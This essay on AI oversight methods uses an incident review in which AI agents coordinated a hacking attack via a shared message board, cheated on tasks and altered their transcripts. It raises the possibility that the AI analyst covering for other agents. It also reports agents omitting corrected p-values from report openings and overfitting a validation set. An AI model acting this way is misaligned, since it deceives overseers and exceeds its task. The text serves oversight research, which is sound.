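Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made their account too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deceptiveness, and that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The first error would make the agents look less dangerous and the second would make them look more dangerous, so readers cannot correct for the bias just by assuming that the truth is somewhat worse than the published account.

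All of these could be honest mistakes, but the researchers could not rule out deliberate deception. Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the later set came from Sol agents. Reading about agents that helped each other might also have made an analysis agent more likely to do the same. The researchers noticed no specific lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that their method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that avoided showing them the most concerning material. Spot checks could expose a false statement in a report, but were much less likely to expose an omission, because the analysis agents had usually chosen the passages that people checked.

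### What the random checks support

The researchers repeated the message test on the final dataset with 100 newly drawn messages. An analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author, but could not trace one. This is good evidence that the agents in the dataset wrote nearly everything on the board, since a single failure in 100 would be unlikely if the true failure rate were much above 5%. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity because many have gaps.

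Although an AI did the tracing, anyone with access can easily verify a successful trace by opening the transcript and checking that the agent posted the message. The test measures the share of messages covered, which may differ from the share of agents covered, because an agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted a single message. The test does not cover what agents wrote elsewhere or whether anyone interpreted the messages correctly.

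Another check used 30 randomly sampled transcripts to estimate the reach of the agent that coordinated much of the work. Nine belonged to agents that had at some point received an assignment from this coordinator, directly or through others. Its reach therefore went well beyond a few vivid examples, although with only 30 transcripts the true share could be about 15% to 50%. The sample provides less evidence about how well the coordination worked, so for that the published account relies on case histories that the analysis agents pieced together.

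The third check supports the order of events. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions at which an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between. They are precise enough to establish that agents found working Hugging Face credentials the day before the main attack.

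The estimated times may not be accurate enough to establish which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have altered their transcripts before the agent whose method spread, and the researchers mention inaccurate times as a possible explanation. They also ran a much larger test, in which they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time. But known times tend to be close together, so this test mostly covered stretches where estimation was easy. Elsewhere, especially near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate could be hours off.

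The storage area that held the message board also contained about 18.8 million other entries. Wijk and colleagues state that over 90% of these related to cheating on hacking tasks, based on "a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol". The sample was probably sound if Sol drew the entries with a random number generator, but if it picked entries that seemed typical to it, nobody can calculate a margin of error.

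Sol examined the other sample to assess whether the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. To save time, the researchers drew its 10 to 30 transcripts from the first set of about 285. A random draw from that set can represent only the agents that OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion had found. The researchers quote several agents saying they knew, which is still strong evidence that many did, but the sample does not show how common this was among all 1,200 agents.

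### Claims that rest on the analysts' choices

None of the three main checks tested what Sol concluded about the agents' motives, their ethical doubts or their efforts to hide. On these topics, the published account relies mainly on quotations and anecdotes that analysis agents selected. A quotation shows that an agent had the quoted thought, but a striking one may not be typical of the agents' thoughts. The researchers also could not always read enough of the surrounding transcript to confirm an anecdote.

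Sol examined the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and concluded that 97 of them wanted information about the scoring program or access to it. Because Sol had to classify all 100, it couldn't base this figure on a few memorable agents. But the figure still depends on Sol's judgement, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully.

The claim that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans is less reliable, because it depends on what Sol did not find. Sol searched every transcript and reported only rare, weak examples, but the researchers warn that stronger cases could exist, particularly if there were only a few. The early deception sweep had already missed the tampering, and an analyst that sympathised with the agents would be especially likely to overlook such behaviour or explain it away.

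### The case for using AI anyway

Wijk and colleagues defend their method by saying that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. The volume of text supports this, since three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to read the equivalent of 10,000 novels once. The researchers checked what they could by hand and improved the results somewhat by changing their instructions to Sol, but they still had to rely substantially on its conclusions.

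The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written better calibrated reports. They are therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Wijk and colleagues also knew about the weakness before they began. They cite METR's May 2026 risk report, which found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and gave evidence that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

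Greenblatt adds that the incident was not easy to understand even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating. Each analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and its explanations were often overconfident. He thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help that better AI provides.

The shortage of time is a good reason to let AI do most of the reading, but not to let Sol choose the sample of 18.8 million entries, because a person can draw random numbers in a few minutes.

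## Searching in one part of the record and judging in another

An overseer can search as selectively as it likes if somebody then tests its claims on material it has never seen. In *sample splitting*, an investigator divides the record at random, lets the overseer look for claims in one part, and keeps the other part hidden for testing them. In *A note on data splitting with e-values*, Vovk (2020) revisits the statistician David Cox's 1975 analysis of the method.

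Suppose a developer has 2,000 transcripts of a coding agent, gives an AI overseer a random 1,000 of them, and seals the rest. The overseer follows its hunches and picks 40 transcripts in which tests failed. In 12 of these, the agent told the user that the tests had passed, so the overseer reports that the agent misstates failed tests, apparently about 30% of the time. The developer then draws 50 transcripts with failed tests at random from the sealed half, and a fresh judge finds four misstatements, a rate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19%. If the true rate were 30%, only about one in 6,000 random samples of 50 would contain four or fewer misstatements.

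The 12 cases that the overseer cited still happened. The sealed half corrects the estimate of how common they are, but not the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, an agent that never misstates anything has about a 24% chance of getting four or more flags in 50 reports, so a person should read the four flagged transcripts.

### Why the search does not matter

By the time anyone opens the sealed half, the overseer has already settled on its claim. Suppose the developer's test has at most a 5% chance of confirming any particular false claim. Which claim the overseer brings depends on what it saw in its own half, so if the claim is false, the chance of confirming it is an average over everything the overseer might have seen:

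P(false confirmation) = Σ P(overseer's half is *a*) × P(test confirms the claim drawn from *a*)

The last factor is never more than 5%, so neither is the average. It makes no difference whether the overseer considered one hypothesis or 300, or stopped as soon as it was convinced. D'Alessandro and Thoresen (2025), in *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, point out that splitting needs no assumptions about the selection method, as long as selection uses only its own part of the data. The overseer may still bring as many false claims as before. Grosso and colleagues, writing about particle physics, say that splitting keeps the look-elsewhere effect out of the evaluation but does not reduce it.

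Claims that a language model draws from transcripts can sound convincing and still fail a test. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the board game Diplomacy and had other models propose claims about how its play had changed during training. Three experts rated these claims highly. The researchers then showed judge models pairs of passages from early and late in training and asked which came later, with and without the claim. Only 3 of the 14 claims significantly improved the judges' answers. The passages were just 250 tokens long, so a true claim about long-term strategy could have failed. But the researchers did not strictly separate the test material from the games that had suggested the claims, which should have made the test easier to pass.

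*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates searching from judging but holds back no transcripts for testing. AI "scouts" propose claims after reading a small sample of transcripts, and AI "investigators" test each claim on every transcript, including the ones the scouts read. Apart from the investigators' errors, this shows how often something happened in this record. But if the claim is about how the agent will behave in future, or whether a pattern explains its failures, the transcripts that suggested the claim also help to confirm it. This overlap matters little if the scouts read 40 of 5,000 transcripts, but a lot if they read 40 of 100.

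### Dividing and sealing the record

Excerpts from the same run depend on each other, so the developer must keep each run whole. Runs can also depend on each other, so the developer often has to divide the record into larger units. Suppose agents attempt every task 20 times, and in one task a faulty tool prints "OK" after a failed test. If the developer divides the record by run, both halves will contain runs of that task. The overseer will find misstatements in one half and the judge will confirm them in the other, even though the agents' only fault was to trust one broken tool. Dividing by task puts all 20 runs in the same half. D'Alessandro and Thoresen give the same rule for any data that come in clusters. Similar requests from a returning user also form a cluster, as do runs by agents involved in the same incident. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents shared a message board,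 so the whole attack would have to go into one half.

Clusters also make the confidence interval too narrow. If the 50 sealed transcripts came from ten tasks with five runs each, and results within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the transcripts would contain about as much information as 17 independent ones.

The overseer must not be able to reach the sealed half. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) recommends keeping the test data out of the agent's working directory, restricting its file permissions and turning off its internet access, because a coding agent could otherwise download the data itself. In that study, the researchers assembled the test data only after the agent had finished searching. A developer could easily forget about an AI overseer's search tool, which may index the whole record and show hits from both halves. Suppose 20 kinds of misconduct each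 have a true rate of 8%, and the overseer can see how often each occurs in the 50 test transcripts. If it reports the most frequent one, the test will find about eight cases on average, or 16%.

The developer also needs to write down the claim and the scoring rule before opening the sealed half. The rule should define a misstatement, specify which transcripts count and fix how many the judge will read. Suppose that, besides the four false reports, six of the 50 transcripts end with a message that doesn't mention the tests. A developer who decides after reading them that silence counts as a misstatement will report a misstatement rate of 20% instead of 8%. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) addresses a similar problem for researchers who invent their categories while reading. It recommends developing the categories on one set of texts and using them to take measurements on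 another.

Finally, the judge should not see the overseer's notes. If five of the 50 reports are ambiguous, and a judge who has read 12 vivid examples of dishonesty counts all five as misstatements, the result rises from 4 to 9 in 50, or 18%. The developer can tell the judge what to look for by asking a neutral question, such as whether the final message reports the test results accurately. The developer could also measure the judge's false-positive rate by mixing in transcripts known to contain no misstatement.

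### What splitting costs

Splitting makes real effects harder to confirm because only part of the data goes into the test. Cox calculated the loss for a simple case in which one of several groups has an average above zero and the rest average zero. The investigator picks the group with the highest average in one part of the data and tests it in the other. With ten groups, a fairly strong effect and a 1% significance level, a method that uses all the data and corrects for the search picks the right group and confirms the effect 82% of the time. Splitting does both 64% of the time when 40% of the data goes to the search. Across the cases he studied, Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%.

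For an AI overseer, the loss may be smaller, because it couldn't have read everything anyway. The overseer in the example opened 40 of its 1,000 transcripts, and it could not have read more if it had been given another 1,000. The main extra work is reading the 50 test transcripts. Corrections that use all the data don't require setting any aside, but unlike splitting, they have to account for how the search worked.

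The answer can also depend on the random split. Vovk simulated data sets like Cox's, split each one 100 times, and found that effects of moderate strength were often significant in some splits but not in others. This tempts an investigator to keep splitting until the answer looks right, so the developer should fix the split in advance.

Vovk's remedy is to average the results of many splits using *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, whereas averaging p-values requires an extra correction. But each new split would need a fresh copy of the overseer, because the old one has already read some of the newly sealed transcripts. The copies may also make different claims, in which case the average could show that something is wrong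 with the agent without establishing which claim is right.

Splitting works worst for rare events. If a behaviour occurs in only two of the 2,000 transcripts, there is a 50% chance that both land in the same half, in which case either the overseer never sees the behaviour or the judge has nothing to confirm it with. Even if each half contains one case, a sample of 50 will probably miss it. A developer who wants to know whether one agent stole a password should therefore read that agent's transcript instead of looking for a second theft. The judge can use the sealed half only to test claims that the overseer has thought of, so finding other kinds of misconduct requires random checks of unread material.

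### Dividing each observation

*Data thinning* and *data fission* divide the information within each observation, so every observation contributes to both the search and the test. Suppose an agent made 30 unexplained edits in one run. The developer tosses a coin for each edit, gives the overseer the number of heads and keeps the number of tails for the judge. If the number of edits follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate, the two counts are independent. The number of tails is then no more likely to be high when the number of heads is high by chance.

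If a measurement has normally distributed errors, the developer can draw random noise with the same variance as the errors, add it to the measurement to make the overseer's version, and subtract it to make the judge's version. The errors in the two versions are independent, but each version has twice the error variance of the original.

*Data fission* (2021) shows that, when the observations are alike, fission can leave as much information for the test, on average, as ordinary splitting. But both fission and thinning require knowing how the data arose. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, note that the original work gave a simple recipe only for normal and Poisson data, and describe their own recipes for many other distributions. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) adds that, for normal data, the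 variance must be known. Similarly, if the edits come in bursts instead of at a steady rate, the coin-toss method leaves the two counts related, and a run that looks suspicious to the overseer will tend to look suspicious to the judge too.

Dharamshi, Zou and Witten (2026) relax these requirements in *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*. They also add and subtract noise, but they let the two versions depend on each other, then remove the part of the judge's version that would be predictable from the overseer's version if the claim were false. This works for a wide range of continuous measurements and counts.

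None of these methods applies directly to text, because a transcript is not a number with a known error distribution. Giving the overseer the odd sentences and the judge the even ones would still show both the same events. The methods could apply to numbers derived from text, such as a judge's scores. A developer could pick the worst transcripts using one version of the scores and estimate how bad they are using the other. With an AI judge, it is simpler to have the judge score the chosen transcripts again. Rescoring requires no assumption about the distribution, but it removes only errors that vary from one reading to the next, not consistent ones such as mistaking bluntness for hostility.

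### Fresh runs

If the target is an AI, the developer can run it again to get new test data. After the overseer claims that the coding agent misstates failed tests, the developer could give the same version of the agent 200 new tasks in which some tests are bound to fail. If it misstates the results in 16 runs, the rate is again 8%, but the 95% interval narrows to about 5% to 13%. The developer can also search the whole original record, because the new runs provide the test. New runs can also test for rare behaviours, but the developer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs.

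*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) uses fresh tests in experiments on inferring the meanings of invented words. A language model proposes up to five rules for what a word means. A program discards the rules that contradict any earlier observation, then puts the rest through four new tests it specified in advance. Four tests are enough to eliminate a badly wrong rule but not one that is nearly right. A false rule that gives the correct answer 70% of the time will pass all four 24% of the time.

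Fresh runs can also test the limits of a claim. *AdaT²* (2026) applies this to agents that follow a policy, such as one on changing reservations. A language model reads existing conversations and writes general statements about what the agent does under a given condition. The method then turns each statement into new test conversations, some of which change the condition to see what the agent does. It assumes that the agent follows its policy in most conversations, so a fault that appears in most of them would look like correct behaviour.

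The new runs must resemble the situations the claim is about. A rate measured on tasks designed to provoke lying is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use, for the same reason that Petri's absolute scores are hard to interpret. The target may also recognise a test and behave differently. If it recognised the test in 60% of the new runs and reported honestly in all of those, a true rate of 8% would appear as 3.2%. Comparing the new runs with sealed transcripts from ordinary use could reveal such a gap, but not its cause.

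New runs cannot establish what happened in a one-off incident. If OpenAI gave another 1,200 agents the same hacking tasks, the new agents might never find a way to exchange messages. Even if they did, their motives would not prove what the original agents intended.

### Asking the sealed half more than once

An overseer whose claim fails will often want to revise it and try again. Suppose the developer mentions that three of the four misstatements in the sealed sample came when the user was in a hurry. The overseer now claims that the agent misstates failed tests under time pressure. Testing this on the same 50 transcripts would be circular, because the claim came from them.

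Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the part of the record used for judging. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to bound the added risk of error. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each might lead the overseer to a different next claim. If the test has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the developer about any claim fixed in advance, that chance can rise to about one in a thousand for a claim chosen after ten answers. After 20 answers, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

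In August 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *The reusable holdout*. They simulated an analyst who had 10,000 data points to search and another 10,000 that were sealed. The labels were assigned by coin toss, so no method could truly predict them more than 50% of the time. The analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed most closely related to the labels in the first set, kept those that showed a similar relationship in the sealed data, and combined them into one prediction rule. When tested on the same sealed data, the rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. An overseer could make the same mistake by checking many possible signs of cheating against the sealed half of a record, combining the ones that pass, and testing the combination on that same half.

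Their solution, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the sealed data:

1. The analyst submits a question with a numerical answer, along with an estimate from the data it has explored.
2. The program compares the estimate with the sealed data. If the two are within a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it returns the analyst's own estimate and reveals nothing more.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the figure from the sealed data with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
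4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If the overseer claimed a rate of 30% and the actual rate in the sealed half was 8%, the program might return 9%. The noise hides the effect of any single transcript, so the overseer can't tailor its next claim to quirks in a few transcripts. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

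How many questions an analyst can reliably answer with a sealed set depends mostly on whether they choose the questions in advance. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of reliable answers from *n* data points can grow exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes every question beforehand, but only in proportion to *n* if each question depends on earlier answers. The reusable holdout raises the second rate to *n*². For Thresholdout, the *n*² limit applies to estimates that fail the check, and the number that pass can be far larger. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can answer many more than *n*² questions if the analyst may choose them freely.

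These growth rates are misleading for records of ordinary size. Suppose a developer wants to answer 100 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the answers together, and allows for ten failed estimates. The original guarantee for Thresholdout would require about 14 million sealed transcripts, while using a fresh random sample for each question would take about 42,000. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that even improved guarantees often do no better than simple splitting, because they have to hold against an analyst who is trying to fool the test. Their alternative, Guess and Check, takes an estimate and a margin of error. Each wrong guess widens the later margins, while correct guesses have little effect on them. In their experiments, it beat simple splitting even with modest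 data sets.

Most analysts are not trying to game the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which progress on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks largely carried over to new test data. But in that paper's own experiment, Claude-based agents had access to a validation set and were told to maximise their score on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than their score on separate data. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar risk for agents that repeatedly revise their methods in response to test results. A developer who rewards an overseer for every confirmed claim would encourage the same behaviour.

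With 1,000 sealed transcripts, a developer can avoid most of this by having the overseer submit all its claims before anyone opens the sealed half. In theory, if a judge scored all 1,000 transcripts for every claim, that would be enough to check about 12 million such claims to within 10 percentage points. For follow-up questions, the developer can divide the sealed transcripts into 20 batches of 50, use a new batch each time, and generate new runs once all the batches have been used.

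## Correcting a result for the search that produced it

A developer cannot always keep part of the record sealed, because the record may be too small to divide or the overseer may already have read all of it. The alternative is to let the overseer search everything and then adjust the result to account for the search.

### A fixed list of possible claims

In the earlier example, a developer compared two identical targets on 38 dimensions, accepted a 5% risk of error on each, and had an 86% chance of finding at least one false difference. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk by the number of comparisons, which leaves 5% / 38, or 0.13%, for each dimension. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false difference is now at most 5%, even if the dimensions are related. Multiplying every p-value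 by 38 and keeping the 5% threshold has the same effect. P-values of 0.001 and 0.01 become 0.038 and 0.38, and only the first is still below 0.05.

The overseer can report any dimension it likes, for any reason, because the whole list is free of false differences at least 95% of the time. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) extends this protection to regression, where an analyst chooses which variables to include in a model. A variable's apparent effect depends on which others are in the model, so ten variables give 1,023 possible models and 5,120 effects. The method makes the margins of error wide enough to hold for all the effects at once, so the results stay valid even if the analyst chose the model informally and can't say how. But the correction allows for the worst possible search of the list, and D'Alessandro and Thoresen describe the results as usually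 very conservative.

An AI overseer that reads freely has no such list. Somebody would have to write one before the search and include every claim the overseer might have made about any record it could have received, even claims it never considered because it followed other leads in the record it did receive.

### Agents that correct their own results

AI agents often try to correct for their own searches. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents 100 simulated data sets from an invented trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of its nine outcomes, each with two follow-up dates. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let the agents compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants as they saw fit. A single test chosen in advance would have found a significant effect about 5% of the time.

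| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Of these, applied a correction | Of these, gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Of these, gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings, but usually left the corrected figure out of the opening. A developer who reads only the first paragraph of an overseer's report could be misled by the same omission.

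The agents correct only for the tests they happened to run, so moving the corrected figure to the top would not be enough. In another experiment, GPT-6.1-Sol analysed a classic data set on minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. It reported a p-value of 0.027, counted 26 analyses, and multiplied the two to get a corrected p-value of 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. Multiplying the original p-value by those counts would have given corrected values from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.

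At least a quarter of the reruns also chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Together, the reruns produced 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises any p-value above 0.008 to 1. Correcting only for the analyses on the agent's own list is therefore not enough to make the result valid, even though that correction already makes the result non-significant.

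### Judging a claim by how it was chosen

*Conditional selective inference* needs no list of claims. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) summarizes the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." The method compares a result with the results that would appear by chance when someone selects that claim for testing.

Suppose an overseer compares two identical targets on many dimensions and tests only those where the measured difference exceeds one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. About 32% of dimensions will pass this screen by luck. The usual 5% test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which 5% of all dimensions will exceed. Those dimensions are all among the 32% tested, so about 16% of the tests (5/32) will give a false positive. Fithian and colleagues calculate that requiring 2.41 standard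 errors instead brings the false positive rate among tested dimensions back to 5%.

The new threshold is the same for 38 dimensions as for 38,000, because it controls the error rate among the claims that the overseer tests, not the total number of errors. With 1,000 dimensions and no real differences, about 317 would pass the screen and about 16 of those would still produce false findings.

Conditioning on the selection also uses more of the data than splitting the record, which leaves the whole searched half out of the test. With conditioning, the developer ignores only the fact that the difference exceeded one standard error, and can still count how far beyond that it went.

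To correct a result for the search that produced it, somebody has to describe the selection rule mathematically. This is easy for a rule like "more than one standard error" but hard for an overseer's reasons for following a lead. Even for ordinary statistical procedures, the calculations can become unmanageable. D'Alessandro and Thoresen compared several methods for clustered data and found that plain sample splitting was the most reliable when there were many variables.

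*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) offers a way around this for an analyst who works only with p-values. The method adds random noise to each p-value before the analyst sees it, then bases the test on the information that the noise hid. Two versions of the method allow any selection rule. A developer could use them if an overseer picked suspicious results from a table, but not if the overseer had already read the transcripts behind those results.

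### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues measure the selection rule instead of describing it. An AI agent is a program, so a researcher can reset it, give it different data and see whether it makes the same choice.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of *p*. If there is no real effect and the test is valid, that analysis gives a p-value this low on a share *p* of all data sets. The reader needs to know how often it does so on the data sets where the agent chooses to report it. By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

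corrected p = λ × p

where

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given a p-value this low) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

λ measures how many times likelier the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable than it is overall. Suppose an analysis gives a p-value of 0.03. Across 10,000 data sets with no real effect, it would give a p-value of 0.03 or less on 300. If the agent chooses the analysis on 60 of those 300 (20%), and on 1,000 of the 10,000 overall (10%), λ is 2. Of the 1,000 times the agent reports the analysis, 60 (6%) have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.06, and the finding is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

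The researcher estimates λ as follows:

1. Run the agent's finished code on many random subsets of the data, and sort the subsets into those with a p-value at or below the reported one ("favourable") and the rest.
2. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one of the subsets, and let it do its own analysis. Repeat this for many subsets of both kinds.
3. Have each copy state which analysis it chose, then show it a description of the original analysis and ask whether the two match.
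4. Calculate the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable subsets (*a*₁) and on the others (*a*₀).

Then

λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

The formula weights the two groups by *p* and 1 − *p*, their shares when there is no effect. A real effect would make favourable subsets more common in the actual data.

In one experiment, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data from 46 countries for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, so *a*₁ was 15.8% and *a*₀ was 6.4%. This gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The finding remained significant, although the original p-value had overstated the evidence. In its log, the agent described its comparison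 of six outcomes as a "breadth check", but it also recorded that it chose the one with the clearest negative estimate.

The subsets have to be much smaller than the full data set, because larger ones would share too many of the features that led to the original choice and would not behave like fresh data. They also have to look genuine. In early trials, the agents noticed when the data did not match the accompanying description and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers updated the description for each subset.

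### How well replay works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction with GPT-6-Luna on data with and without real effects. They counted a corrected finding as significant only if the upper limit of its margin of error was below 0.05.

| Data | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial with no effects | 98% | 5.1% |
| Data from three real studies, with a treatment that could have no effect | 97% | 5.9% |
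| Simulated trial in which employment rose by 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial in which employment rose by 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but when the real effect was modest, it also removed about half of the findings. A test of employment, chosen in advance, would have detected the modest effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99%.

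In the trial with no effects, the copies chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsets and 0.3% of the others. Where the researchers could estimate λ from both groups, its median was 19, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.19. For 19 of the 99 data sets, none of the 640 copies chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate λ and did not count the finding as confirmed.

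A developer can't measure λ once and reuse it, because λ depends on the task. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00 and usually declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result, even though the prompt asked it to. Yet in the simulated trial with no effects, it led with a significant finding 74% of the time.

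The method assumes that the p-value is valid for an analysis chosen in advance, that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, and that the prompt is independent of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues call the second assumption "trust your agent". It is a strong assumption to make about an overseer that might be covering for another AI system. The third assumption fails if a developer reads the early findings and redirects the overseer, because the developer's choices become part of the search and replaying the overseer does not reproduce them.

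The agent also has to choose the same analysis reasonably often, which is less likely with a vague prompt such as "find something interesting". Finally, λ must be about as large for the full data as for the small subsets. A weak pattern that sways the agent in the full data may be invisible in a subset a tenth of the size, and running more copies would not fix this. Running the copies can also take a lot of computing time. In some experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code for that analysis took to run.

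These experiments all concerned data analysis. A developer could probably apply the method to an AI overseer by replaying it on random subsets of the tasks, provided the overseer's claim comes with a p-value. An example is the claim that target A misstates failed tests more often than target B. The method can't correct a verdict that the agent in run 412 was cheating, because that verdict has no p-value.

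### Clean controls

A developer can correct an overseer's verdict for the effect of the search by repeating the entire search on *clean controls*, which are targets known to lack the behaviour being investigated. The overseer gets the same instructions, tools and budget for each control as for the original target. Its verdicts on the controls show what verdicts this kind of search tends to produce when the behaviour is absent.

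The developer needs to choose a score in advance, such as the overseer's stated probability of guilt, and rank the suspect among the controls. If the suspect is innocent and otherwise interchangeable with *m* controls, it is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places. This gives a p-value of

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (m + 1)

Suppose the overseer is 90% confident that the suspect cheats, but is at least as confident about 3 of 19 controls. Counting the suspect, that is 4 out of 20, so the p-value is 20%, which is weak evidence that the suspect cheats. The overseer's confidence does not have to be well calibrated, because an overconfident overseer will be overconfident about the controls too. The comparison with controls also accounts for the overseer ending its search once it is convinced, since it can do the same on every control.

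With *m* controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (*m* + 1), so a developer needs at least 19 controls to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. The saboteur game had two benign models, so this method could not have given a p-value below 1/3 for any saboteur. The human auditor in that game had other evidence, because he could read what the models had done.

Using clean controls to correct an AI overseer's verdict extends the replay idea, but these experiments did not test it. In the closest trial, Gunsilius and colleagues took 49 simulated data sets with a real effect on employment, for all of which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis. They ranked each p-value among the p-values from 51 runs in which the agent had reported that analysis on data with no effect. Of the 49 findings, 39 remained significant, compared with 30 under the agent's own corrections. The particle physicists' program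 GAME also made this kind of comparison, by hiding a real graph among a hundred simulated ones.

The controls must resemble the suspect in everything except guilt. Their records should be about the same size, since a larger one gives the overseer more chances to find something odd. The targets should also have similar abilities and tasks. In the saboteur game, the production model would have been a poor control because its scores were much lower. The overseer should not know which target is the suspect, or it may press that one harder.

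Developers also can't easily be sure that a control is innocent. They can train benign versions of the suspect, as Anthropic did for the saboteur game, but these versions may have faults that nobody has noticed. A control with such faults will tend to score high and push the suspect down the ranking, so treating it as innocent is more likely to hide misconduct than to produce a false accusation.

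A low p-value shows that the overseer found the suspect more alarming than it usually finds innocent targets, but the cause could be something harmless, such as an unusually blunt manner, so somebody still has to read the evidence. The controls also add a lot of work. An audit like Anthropic's produces about 2,100 transcripts, so 19 controls would require about 40,000 more. The developer could reuse these for later suspects of the same kind if the overseer and its settings stayed the same.

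### E-values for an overseer that stops when convinced

E-values, which Vovk used to combine the results of many splits, also allow for early stopping with less work when the evidence consists of many similar cases. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

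Suppose the hypothesis is that a coding agent misstates failed tests no more than 5% of the time, and the overseer bets that the rate is 20%. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything on each report it checks. A misstatement multiplies its money by the likelihood ratio 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. An honest report multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

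0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × (0.80 / 0.95) = 1

so the overseer can't expect to gain. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that its money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore act as soon as the total reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm will be at most 5%, however often the overseer checks the total. It would get there with three misstatements in nine reports, four in 18 or five in 27. Repeating an ordinary 5% test as the data arrive offers no such protection.

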